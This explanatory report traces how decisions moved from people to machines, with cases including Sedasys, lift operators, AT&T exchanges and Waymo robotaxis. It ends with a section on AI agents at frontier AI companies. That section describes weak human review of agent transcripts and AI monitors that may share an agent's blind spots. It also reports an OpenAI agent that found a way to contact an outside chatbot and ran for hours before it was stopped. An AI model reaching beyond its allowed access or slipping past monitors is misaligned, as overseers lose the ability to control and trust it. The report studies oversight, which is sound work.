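By late 2026 courts had settled very little of this. Experts told Bettelheim that there were few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. The law professor David Simon said in Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (2025) that an AI's output was unlikely to define negligence unless courts accepted the AI as the standard of care. A patient who sued over a refusal to use AI would also have to show that it would probably have prevented the harm, which may be hard if nobody can recreate what the system would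 have found at the time.

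## How much do professional status, organised workers and public taste protect human authority?

Many rules that reserve decisions for people exist because a profession, a union or worried voters asked for them. Workers can also keep a machine out where no law excludes it, by ignoring its output or going on strike. Their motives are fairly easy to guess, but it is harder to tell when they have the power to succeed.

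### Why experts resist formulas

Grove and Meehl suggested six reasons why psychologists, doctors and social workers kept trusting their own judgement after decades of studies favouring formulas. They ran no experiments to measure how much each reason mattered, but each could be tested.

| Reason | Example or explanation | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of unemployment | With a formula, 2 social workers could do the work of 20 who write reports for judges | Do experts with secure jobs resist less? |
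| Self-image | Senior law partners learn that paralegals predict court rulings as well as they do | Do experts resist even when their jobs are safe? |
| Attachment to theory | An expert's favourite theory adds nothing to a table of past cases | Do experts with different theories resist to different degrees? |
| Belief that formulas dehumanise people | A client feels treated as an object | Do objections fade if a sympathetic person explains the result? |
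| Dislike of machines that compete with minds | Chess programs bothered people who weren't chess masters | Do people with nothing at stake object too? |
| Poor training | Many practitioners have never heard of the studies | Do they change their methods after learning about them? |

Self-image is the reason most clearly about professional status. Fear of unemployment is mainly about income, and dislike of clever machines is about the status of people in general. Grove and Meehl thought the biggest factor was probably poor training, which doesn't require anyone to feel threatened. They guessed that no more than about two dozen American psychology departments strongly emphasised scientific proof when training clinicians.

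They dismissed the complaint about dehumanising. They argued that a doctor who picks penicillin because studies show it works better can still be kind to the patient, and that choosing a worse method because it feels warmer puts the practitioner's feelings ahead of the patient's good. The most common objection in the 2009 survey of psychologists, that formulas are conceptually misguided, suggests attachment to theory or poor training more than fear of unemployment, although few people would admit in a survey that they were protecting their income.

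Critics reply that experts may have good reasons to resist formulas. The psychologist Robert Holt, whom Grove and Meehl name as an opponent, had argued since the 1950s that many studies tested clinicians who hadn't had a chance to study what they were predicting. Grove and Meehl answered this kind of objection with an experiment in which judges learned after each case whether they had been right. After 861 rounds, the judges still did worse than an equation with four variables. Grove and Meehl also pointed out that the same feedback could improve the formula.

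Grove and Meehl's six reasons explain, at most, why experts object. Loan officers presumably feared for their jobs and took pride in their judgement too, but lenders still replaced much of the officers' work with credit scores.

### How a profession turns status into power

Unlike a loan officer's job, a doctor's is illegal to do without a licence. Members of a profession often sit on the boards that enforce its licensing rules. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state dental board. When non-dentists began whitening teeth for less, the board sent them dozens of letters ordering them to stop. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board can face a competition lawsuit unless the state actively supervises it.

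Senior members of a profession also help decide what training newcomers need and where they can get it, so outsiders can't quickly qualify when demand rises. Professional societies write guidelines on who should perform a task. Hospitals copy these into their own rules, and courts treat them as evidence of good practice. Such rules were mostly a response to human competitors, but they can also exclude a machine unless a licensed person takes responsibility for it.

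### Sedasys

Propofol is a fast-acting, short-lasting sedative. Its American label says only people trained in general anaesthesia, and not involved in the procedure, should give it for general anaesthesia or closely monitored sedation. In 2005 the gastroenterologists' professional body asked the FDA to remove that wording so that its members, who examine the gut with a camera, could use propofol without an anaesthetist. Anaesthetists testified at an FDA hearing on the request, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005). The restriction was still in place in 2013.

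The review *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* reports that staff other than anaesthetists can give propofol safely, with similar outcomes. It also reports that the share of American outpatient colonoscopies involving anaesthesia services rose from 16.7% in 2006 to 58.1% in 2015, at considerable expense and with little effect on quality. The label had therefore protected anaesthetists from competition from other medical staff before any machine arrived.

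Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys offered a way around it. The machine gave propofol through a drip while monitoring the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. A voice in the patient's ear repeatedly asked them to squeeze a handset, to check that they could still respond. If breathing or oxygen fell too far, the machine reduced or stopped the drug. This let a gastroenterologist and nurses sedate patients without an anaesthetist in the room. Sedasys cost $150–200 per use, while an anaesthetist's fees could reach $2,000, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015).

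Anaesthetists lobbied against Sedasys for years. An advisory panel recommended approval in 2009, but the FDA rejected the machine in 2010, and the anaesthetists' society publicly supported the rejection, according to Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA’s Rejection of Johnson & Johnson’s Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. The FDA wanted the machine compared with anaesthetists. Johnson & Johnson complained that the agency had never asked for such a comparison before, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*.

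The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013 for light or moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults during two procedures, colonoscopy and a camera examination of the upper gut. The trial behind the approval compared it with older sedatives that nurses gave under a gastroenterologist's direction. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), Sedasys patients having colonoscopies suffered less from low blood oxygen. Sedasys patients also recovered faster, but more of them became more deeply sedated than intended. Some of the advantage probably came from propofol, the drug Sedasys gives, and the trial didn't show whether the machine was better than an anaesthetist.

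Sedasys reached the market in October 2014. Seven months later only four American hospitals were using it, and in March 2016 Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes the failure to opposition from anaesthetists, but also to the short list of approved procedures and the need for a clinician to step in to raise the dose. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, mention only practical failings, such as dosing too slow for short procedures and sedation too light to satisfy patients and doctors. Both work in hospital anaesthesia departments, so they may have overlooked their colleagues' lobbying. Johnson & Johnson was also reorganising its whole medical device business at the time, according to Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*.

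The most damaging limit was probably the FDA's requirement that an anaesthesia professional be on site and ready to help. A hospital that has to keep one available saves much less by using a machine. The FDA was willing to drop the requirement after two more studies, but its terms were strict. The requirement would stay if anaesthesia professionals had to rescue two of the 7,430 patients in one study, or if a single alarm went unanswered in the other, smaller study.

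The opposition is hard to separate from the limits, because the anaesthetists' society switched to pushing for restrictive guidelines once approval looked likely. But the cases of unexpectedly deep sedation also gave the FDA its own safety reason. Anaesthetists probably helped to delay and narrow the approval, and the machine was probably too limited to sell well under those conditions. Sedasys is weak evidence that a profession can stop a better machine, because nobody had shown that the machine was superior to an anaesthetist.

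### Lift operators

Lift operators' jobs depended on a union and on nervous passengers. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the driverless lift to 1900. People would walk in, see no operator and walk out, and the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with the idea.

Fear can't explain the whole delay, though. The early push-button lifts suited private houses and small apartment buildings, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In 1925, engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for a patent on an operatorless system for a group of fast lifts, but passengers still had to open the doors themselves. The lift engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift, in a Dallas office building, to 1950. That conflicts with Henn's date unless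 Nichols meant lifts with no manual work at all. For a busy office tower, the delay was therefore closer to 25 years than 50, and the Dallas lift came only two years after automatic doors.

In September 1945 New York's lift operators went on strike. Workers in other trades respected the picket lines and struck in sympathy (Parziale, 2021). Henn says the city lost $100 million in taxes and 1.5 million office workers couldn't get to work. By the fifth day both sides had agreed to arbitration (Timaru Herald, *Lift Workers’ Strike*, 1945).

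The strike showed building owners how much they depended on the operators, and the owners demanded a change. The lift industry ran advertisements with children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car. It also installed recorded voices and a large red stop button. The number of operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted by Realtime1960s. That is a drop of about 9% a year. Some young women still refused to board an empty lift in 1963, but their fear didn't save the operators' jobs. Of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, lift operator is the only one that automation has eliminated, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017).

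The strike probably sped up the replacement of operators, which automatic doors and new office towers would have encouraged anyway. Striking was also a risky way for operators to protect their jobs, because the more damage a strike did, the more an owner would pay to replace them and avoid another.

### Dockworkers

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have resisted automation for longer. Rotterdam opened a highly automated container terminal in 1993. More than 30 years later, in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, partly over automation. Its members approved a new contract in February 2025. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, and lets ports add partly automated cranes only if they also protect or add jobs. It runs until 30 September 2030, so the delay has not ended yet.

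An earlier dispute on the West Coast ended in 1960, when the dockworkers' union gave up some of its bargaining power in return for money. The union agreed to let employers bring in labour-saving machinery, and employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

The East Coast union probably has more power than the lift operators did because its contract covers so many ports. A building owner could replace the operators in one building without waiting for anyone else, but a shipping company that wants to avoid the union has few other ports to use. The machines also aren't clearly better, which helps the dockworkers. In 2018 the consulting firm McKinsey found that automated ports cost 15–35% less to operate but were 7–15% less productive.

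### Does the public prefer a human?

Lift passengers got used to the machine, but people often judge machines harshly after seeing them fail. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on algorithm aversion. In most of them, people could earn money by accurately predicting how well business students would do. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a human forecaster, often themselves. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They lost less confidence in a human who made similar mistakes.

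*What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes a later experiment by the same researchers in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only 2 percentage points. The adjusted forecasts were worse than the algorithm's own but better than those of people who relied only on their own judgement.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made a guess, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise the guess. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

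weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Someone who guesses 160 pounds, is advised 180 and settles on 170 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they mostly compared it with strangers. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. National security professionals relied on its advice less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Confidence in one's own judgement may therefore limit reliance on algorithms more than any general dislike of machines does, and it is likely to be strongest among the experts whose work is at stake.

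Moral decisions seem to be different. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in 2018 in which people objected to machines making life-and-death choices in medicine, driving, law and war, even when the outcome was good. Participants thought a machine can't fully think or feel, and they objected less if it only advised a person. The difference between advising and deciding still matters with newer AI. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion, Gray and others, Americans rated ethical advice from the language model GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than a New York Times ethics columnist's.

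In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) attribute people's reluctance to rely on algorithms to several causes, including a wish to stay in control, moral discomfort, and a belief that experts know things an algorithm can't. They also ask whether people's answers to hypothetical questions match what they do in real life. The experience of patients who used Sedasys in Toledo, Ohio, suggests that the two may not match. One patient went in nervous and came out calling the experience "amazing". But we can't tell what most patients would choose from a single hospital that was keen on the machine.

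### When the public asks AI directly

What people do when they don't have to go through a professional is a better guide to public taste. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. Many of them will have seen a doctor as well, so the figure shows that people are willing to consult AI but is little evidence of whether they would let it decide.

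Experiments suggest the same thing. In 2025 Eike Schneiders and colleagues showed people legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model. People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, while those who knew were about equally willing to act on either. That year Shruthi Shekar and colleagues found that people often trusted inaccurate medical answers from AI about as much as doctors' answers. Patients' willingness to use AI is therefore poor evidence that it is good for them, as the medical chatbot study described earlier also suggests.

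All this weakens the argument that the public insists on a human expert, and it gives professions less to block. Anaesthetists could slow Sedasys because it needed FDA approval and then hospitals had to buy it, but a medical society can't stop someone from describing a rash to a chatbot at home. The patient still needs a licensed prescriber to get the cream, so doctors keep control of the prescription while losing some control over what the patient believes before the appointment.

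Professions can still put pressure on the companies that sell the advice. In 2023 the American company DoNotPay planned to use AI to feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court. It cancelled the plan after its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. Illinois's ban on AI therapy also targets providers, since the state can't realistically watch what people type.

### Who gets credit for a proof?

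Theoretical computer scientists, who study what computers can and can't compute efficiently, are letting AI do the work while trying to reserve the credit for people who understand it. STOC, one of their leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. An author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

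These rules do little to hold back machines, because they don't stop a machine from finding a proof or a person from submitting it. They also have a practical purpose. The limit of five papers helps control the number of submissions, which was about 800 for the two previous conferences and had reached 1,665 on the public list for 2027 by November 2026. The video is a check on understanding, much as chess organisers check that a human chose the moves.

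Professional status is also involved, because jobs depend on publications. If anyone with a good model can produce a strong paper, a long list of papers no longer shows much about the person who submitted it. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. An interview would be a harder test than the video, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script but can't prepare for every question.

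## What separates the domains that delegated from those that did not?

Anaesthetists and dockworkers slowed the adoption of machines in their fields, while loan officers and floor brokers barely did. Comparing the four main fields helps explain why.

| Field | Kind of superiority | Rung of control reached | Cost of waiting for a person | Who bears the cost of errors | Could the losers block? | Do users want a human? |
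| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess and Go | Chooses better moves in real use, but can't do the whole job | None during most games; advice in preparation | None, since people pay to watch the thinking | The player | Yes, because organisers ban engines | Yes |
| Lending | Did an underwriter's whole job better in real use, at one large car lender | Control of rules and limits | Some lost customers | The lender, and good borrowers it refuses | No | Little sign of it |
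| Trading | Faster and cheaper at carrying out orders in real use | Control of rules and limits | Ruinous for a market maker | The firm, and occasionally the whole market | Less and less after 2005 | Not for carrying out orders |
| Radiology | Single findings on tests; breast screening in real use, with a radiologist | Required sign-off almost everywhere | Usually tolerable, except in emergencies | Patients, then doctors, hospitals and insurers | Partly, through licensing and lobbying | Unclear |

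How much of the job a machine's lead covers matters more than the size of the lead. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since chess engines are further ahead of people than any credit score is, yet they have no authority during an ordinary tournament game. The car-loan program did everything an underwriter did, and a trading algorithm can carry out an order from start to finish, but nobody has shown that software can read the full range of scans. Part of the difference between lending and radiology can therefore be explained without assuming that something held delegation back.

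Fields that lose more by waiting for a human have generally delegated more to machines, with trading at one end and chess at the other. Emergency scans are an exception. A stroke patient loses a great deal by waiting, but American hospitals use software to move the scan up the queue, and a doctor still reads it.

Errors differ in size, in how soon they show up and in who bears them. A bad loan costs fairly little and shows up within a few years, and the lender takes the loss. A missed cancer may stay hidden for longer, the patient suffers most, and how much the hospital pays can depend on whether a doctor signed off. Chess doesn't fit this pattern, because people still make the moves even though a bad move does little harm and is easy to spot.

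Domains also tended to delegate where practitioners lacked the power to block it. Loan officers had no such power, and the exchange's members lost theirs when the exchange stopped being a members' club. Demand for a human participant sets chess apart, but it can't explain why radiology differs from lending, since patients and borrowers both mainly want the right answer.

One hypothesis from the table, excluding fields where people pay specifically for a human, is that delegation goes fastest where waiting for a person causes significant losses, errors do little damage or are easy to measure, and the people who gain from the machine also decide whether to use it. This hypothesis can be tested on telephone exchanges and driverless cars, which were not used to form it.

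### Telephone exchanges

Early telephone calls went through an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that could do this mechanically. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) tries to explain why automation took nearly a century.

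The hypothesis predicts that AT&T would quickly replace human operators with machines. A wrong number did little harm and was easy to count. AT&T made its own equipment, controlled the companies that ran its exchanges, and stood to keep much of the saving. No law required a human operator.

For almost 30 years, automatic telephone switches were no better than human operators. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Only around 1917 did the switches match operators for speed and accuracy. AT&T then advised its local companies to adopt them in large cities, expecting the work to need 70–80% fewer operators. Even counting from then, the changeover still took 61 years. Dial reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

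Operators were hard to replace because they did much more than connect calls. They timed each call and wrote the billing ticket, helped people who didn't know a number, and sorted out bad connections. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, prices and buildings around them. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name and then giving four digits. They couldn't dial a name, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits to let them dial the first three letters of the exchange. The company also had to teach the public to dial, and some customers resented doing the work themselves. According to the Richmond Fed, local managers valued flexibility and thought no machine could match the service operators gave.

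Feigenbaum and Gross's model shows how a cheaper machine can raise costs. Each activity, such as billing, combines its own task with switching. Automating either one saves α/2, and doing both the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves β. If an activity would otherwise cost $1, and α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, then:

- with both tasks done by hand, it costs 1 − 0.2 = $0.80
- with only switching automated, it costs 1 − 0.15 = $0.85
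- with both automated, it costs 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = $0.50

Replacing only the operators makes the activity more expensive. When β is greater than α/2, it pays to automate everything or nothing, and automating everything takes a large investment.

That helps explain why the switch to dial started slowly, but the time it took to finish had more to do with the size of towns. An exchange with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is over a billion for 45,000 subscribers but only about 2 million for 2,000. Operators struggled in big cities but coped easily in small towns, where automatic switching saved little. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 31% of those ranked 101–500 and 7% of the rest.

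Regulation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. AT&T needed approval to change its prices, but regulators let it earn a return on its equipment, which if anything encouraged it to buy machines. In Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, the switch to automatic exchanges took 64 and 79 years from the first installation. Operators' representatives argued against AT&T at congressional hearings on the job losses, but the company kept automating. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that one unusual company can't settle the question, and that nobody knows how fast AT&T would have automated with more competition.

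The hypothesis predicts the order correctly, since the machines spread first where overloaded operators delayed the most calls. Some small independent companies also bought Strowger's switches early, because they couldn't staff a rural exchange at night and callers would otherwise have had to wait until morning. But it gets the pace badly wrong. It leaves out how easily a task can be separated from the work around it. A lender, for example, could add a credit score to an application without teaching borrowers anything or rebuilding its branches.

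### Driverless cars

The hypothesis predicts that driving will be delegated slowly and unevenly. Human drivers can steer and brake in time, so a taxi company that keeps them loses little besides their wages. Errors can kill, although crashes are easy to count. The companies and passengers who would gain from delegation need permission from governments, which drivers can lobby.

Waymo gives over 500,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). The company decides where and when the cars run, but no person approves each turn. Remote staff can supply information when a car encounters something unusual.

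By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data.

Several choices affect the result:

| How Waymo made the comparison | Probable effect |
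| --- | --- |
| It raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to police | Favours Waymo, but without it the cars would still have about 74% fewer |
| It included all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones | Favours Waymo, compared with a sober professional |
| It included miles driven with nobody in the car | Favours Waymo a little, because an empty car has no one in it to hurt |
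| It gave more weight to human crashes in the areas where Waymo drives most | Makes the comparison fairer, because busy districts have more crashes |
| It made no adjustment for time of day | Works against Waymo if its cars do an unusual share of their driving late at night |

There were also 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. These are a useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone was in the Waymo car, and Waymo made no correction for unreported ones. Newer cars don't seem to explain much of the difference either. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

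The advantage ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of the difference arises because the rate for human drivers is nearly three times as high in San Francisco. There are no good public figures for taxi drivers, the people a robotaxi replaces, and Waymo hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Still, only a very large hidden bias could explain away an 82% reduction, so this is strong evidence of superiority in real use on city streets in places with little snow.

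The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, so it can't show whether California was wrong to ban the cars from them on 11 November 2026. Three Waymos had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another seemed to try to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). But crash statistics don't capture this kind of danger until somebody gets hit. Three cars making the same mistake at one site also looks like a small case of correlated error.

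The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the new ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, though it had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Freeway testing continues with trained staff in the cars (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*). Waymo's freeway driving is therefore limited to supervised testing for now, while its service on city streets is unchanged.

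### Drivers, governors and the size of the fleet

California's regulator isn't generally hostile to driverless vehicles. It greatly enlarged the area where Waymo may operate in November 2025, and in April 2026 it lifted a ban on driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, eight years after lighter driverless vehicles became legal in 2018. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the delay partly to organised labour, which supported bills to restrict the trucks. The governor vetoed one of these bills in 2023. Truck makers must now test with a safety driver before they can operate without one (Insurance Journal, 2026).

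Drivers have had more success elsewhere. New York's governor proposed letting cities outside New York City try driverless taxis, then dropped the plan in February 2026 after opposition from unions, safety campaigners and a drivers' group backed by Uber. No company may run a driverless service anywhere in the state, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026). *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts governor's office abandoned a similar measure under pressure from a union representing 70,000 app drivers.

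Minneapolis council members wanted to require a person in every driverless taxi, citing safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers. The rule would have removed most of the financial reason to run one, because the company would still have to pay somebody to sit in it. The mayor vetoed it, and the council failed to override him in October, as FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reports.

Politicians in all these places could look at the same crash data, so the data alone can't explain their different choices. Some caution is reasonable, because Waymo's figures include hardly any driving in snow, and federal investigators are looking into a Waymo that hit a child near a California school. But app drivers organised against the cars for reasons unrelated to snow. Not all passengers prefer a human driver, either. Jefferson quotes an advocate for blind people who says human drivers sometimes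 refuse riders with guide dogs.

The law isn't the main reason people still do nearly all the driving, though. Waymo (2026) put its total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the cars drove about 51 million in the next three months. At that pace they would cover 205 million miles a year. Americans drive around 3.2 trillion, about 16,000 times as many.

In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis. If that was roughly the whole fleet, each car was covering about 140 miles a day. At that rate, doing 1% of American driving would take more than 600,000 cars. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost over $60 billion, nearly four times the $16 billion Waymo raised in February. A change in New York's law would matter to the state's taxi drivers, but for years it would barely change how much of the country's driving robotaxis do.

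Delegation was slow and patchy, as the hypothesis predicted, and the differences between states support its claim about who decides. But the fleet would be small today even if every state had welcomed it, so the slow pace is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems.

### How much can a few cases show?

With four cases, a factor can match the outcomes by luck. Apart from the rung of control, which is the outcome, the table has five factors. Suppose that none of them had any effect, and that coin flips had decided whether each one favoured delegation in each field. Any one factor would match all four outcomes with a chance of 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is

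1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 28%

The factors also tend to occur together, so the table can't show which matters most. A private firm that chooses its own machine usually also takes the loss and often employs the people the machine replaces. Trading and lending are therefore much alike, except that waiting costs far more in trading.

Knowing how each case turned out also makes it hard to fill in the table fairly. Someone who knows that traders delegated and radiologists didn't may be quicker to call waiting "ruinous" in trading and "tolerable" in radiology. The cases are famous partly because of their outcomes. A fairer test would have people rate a list of jobs chosen in advance, without knowing which ones machines had taken over. Adding "easy to separate from other work" to the hypothesis makes it fit the telephone case, but only new cases can show whether the addition improves the hypothesis.

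Comparisons that hold the machine fixed are more convincing. The same robotaxi can carry passengers in San Francisco but not in Buffalo, and AT&T's switches reached big cities decades before small towns. Places differ in other ways too, but the quality of the machine cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of the outcomes aren't final, either. In 1995, the table would have listed stock trading as a field where people kept much of the control. The radiology entry may already need a footnote, because European software can clear some X-rays and mammograms on its own.

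### A delay or a permanent barrier?

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a better or cheaper machine would weaken the obstacle.

| Obstacle | How long it has lasted | What ended it or could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AT&T's reliance on operators | 1917–1978, counting from when the switches were good enough | Better switches, growing towns and a redesigned business |
| California's ban on heavy driverless trucks | 2018–2026, counting from when lighter vehicles became legal | New rules from the regulator |
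| California's freeway ban on Waymo | Since November 2026 | Proof that Waymo has fixed the problem |
| New York's lack of a law allowing driverless taxis | Still in place | A political deal, perhaps with drivers |
| Ban on engines in over-the-board chess | Since engines became useful to cheats | Spectators losing interest in human players |

Only the chess ban looks permanent by this standard, since stronger engines make organisers more determined to keep them out. New York is harder to judge because a better safety record would weaken one objection to driverless taxis, but cheaper rides would give drivers more reason to fight them.

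Delays can still matter a great deal to people whose jobs are at stake. An 18-year-old who became a telephone operator on Santa Catalina Island in 1920 could have worked there until 65 and retired 11 years before the dial arrived. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that operators in cities that switched early were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

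## How much authority have general AI systems been given so far?

General AI can do most of the cognitive tasks in most jobs, whereas AT&T's switches could only connect calls and Waymo's cars can only drive. A company could in principle hand a whole department over to general AI. The companies that build it have come closest to doing so. They use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little help, to write software, run experiments and check other agents' work.

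Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls this process "handoff". Its November report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), covers doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions separately. The report's figures come mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose what to publish and how to measure it.

### Doing the work

By November 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. That figure measures how much code Claude wrote, so it doesn't show who chose what to build or whether the company needed all of that code.

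In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the economic models of Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent AI evaluator METR, all suggest that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Claude checked Kwa's maths, but no other person did.

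Anthropic also grades its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "AI leads", they do most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. More than 90% of the work is at the "AI collaborates" level or above. The share that AI leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

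An average like this doesn't show how AI-led work is distributed across projects. AI could lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or all the tasks in a quarter of the projects. The average would be the same, but only the second case would include lines of research that run almost without people. Anthropic reported that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. Even AI-led work is officially on the second rung of the ladder of control, required sign-off, because a person approves the output.

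### How much faster is the research?

A company can merge a lot of code without improving its models much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore examined how fast the models were improving. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

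METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace at which Anthropic improves its models has doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers.

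METR's estimate measures how much AI helps, which is different from how much it decides. Agents could double the speed of research while a person approved every step. But the faster the agents work, the more a company loses by making them wait for approval.

### Reviewing the work

Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for possible harmful behaviour. A transcript is the record of an agent's session, and the flags amount to one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 transcripts a week. If the monitors flag two in every thousand, the total is

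100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million transcripts

and people read 50 / 50 million, or 0.0001%. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions reached a further review. Pistillo and colleagues therefore put the human share at under 0.01%.

This figure counts only dedicated safety review. It excludes engineers who read an agent's code before merging it or correct the agent halfway through a task. There is probably a lot of this supervision, since Anthropic also reported that Claude's sessions spent around 80% of their time waiting for a person. The estimate for Anthropic also covers only its most-used internal platform.

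No company could have people read every transcript. At five minutes each, 50 million transcripts a week would keep more than 100,000 full-time reviewers busy. A small sample can still be useful if it contains the sessions that matter, but at Anthropic, an AI monitor chooses and summarises the transcripts before a person sees them. If the monitor has the same blind spot as the agent it is checking, the person will probably never see the problem.

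The companies have invited outsiders to test their monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review the monitors' output. Anthropic said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries or human review. In the United States, airport security officials test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens and counting how many the screeners spot. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to similarly plant flaws in agents' work and measure how many get past both the monitors and the people.

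Even after a problem is detected, a supervisor with the power to stop an agent may still leave it plenty of time to act. When an OpenAI agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that.

### Who makes the decisions?

People still set the broad direction of research and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. The detailed discussion in Apollo's report finds that deployment decisions remain under human control, although the report's summary suggests that companies are increasingly handing them to agents. Agents do seem to be gaining authority over the choice of experiments. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction.

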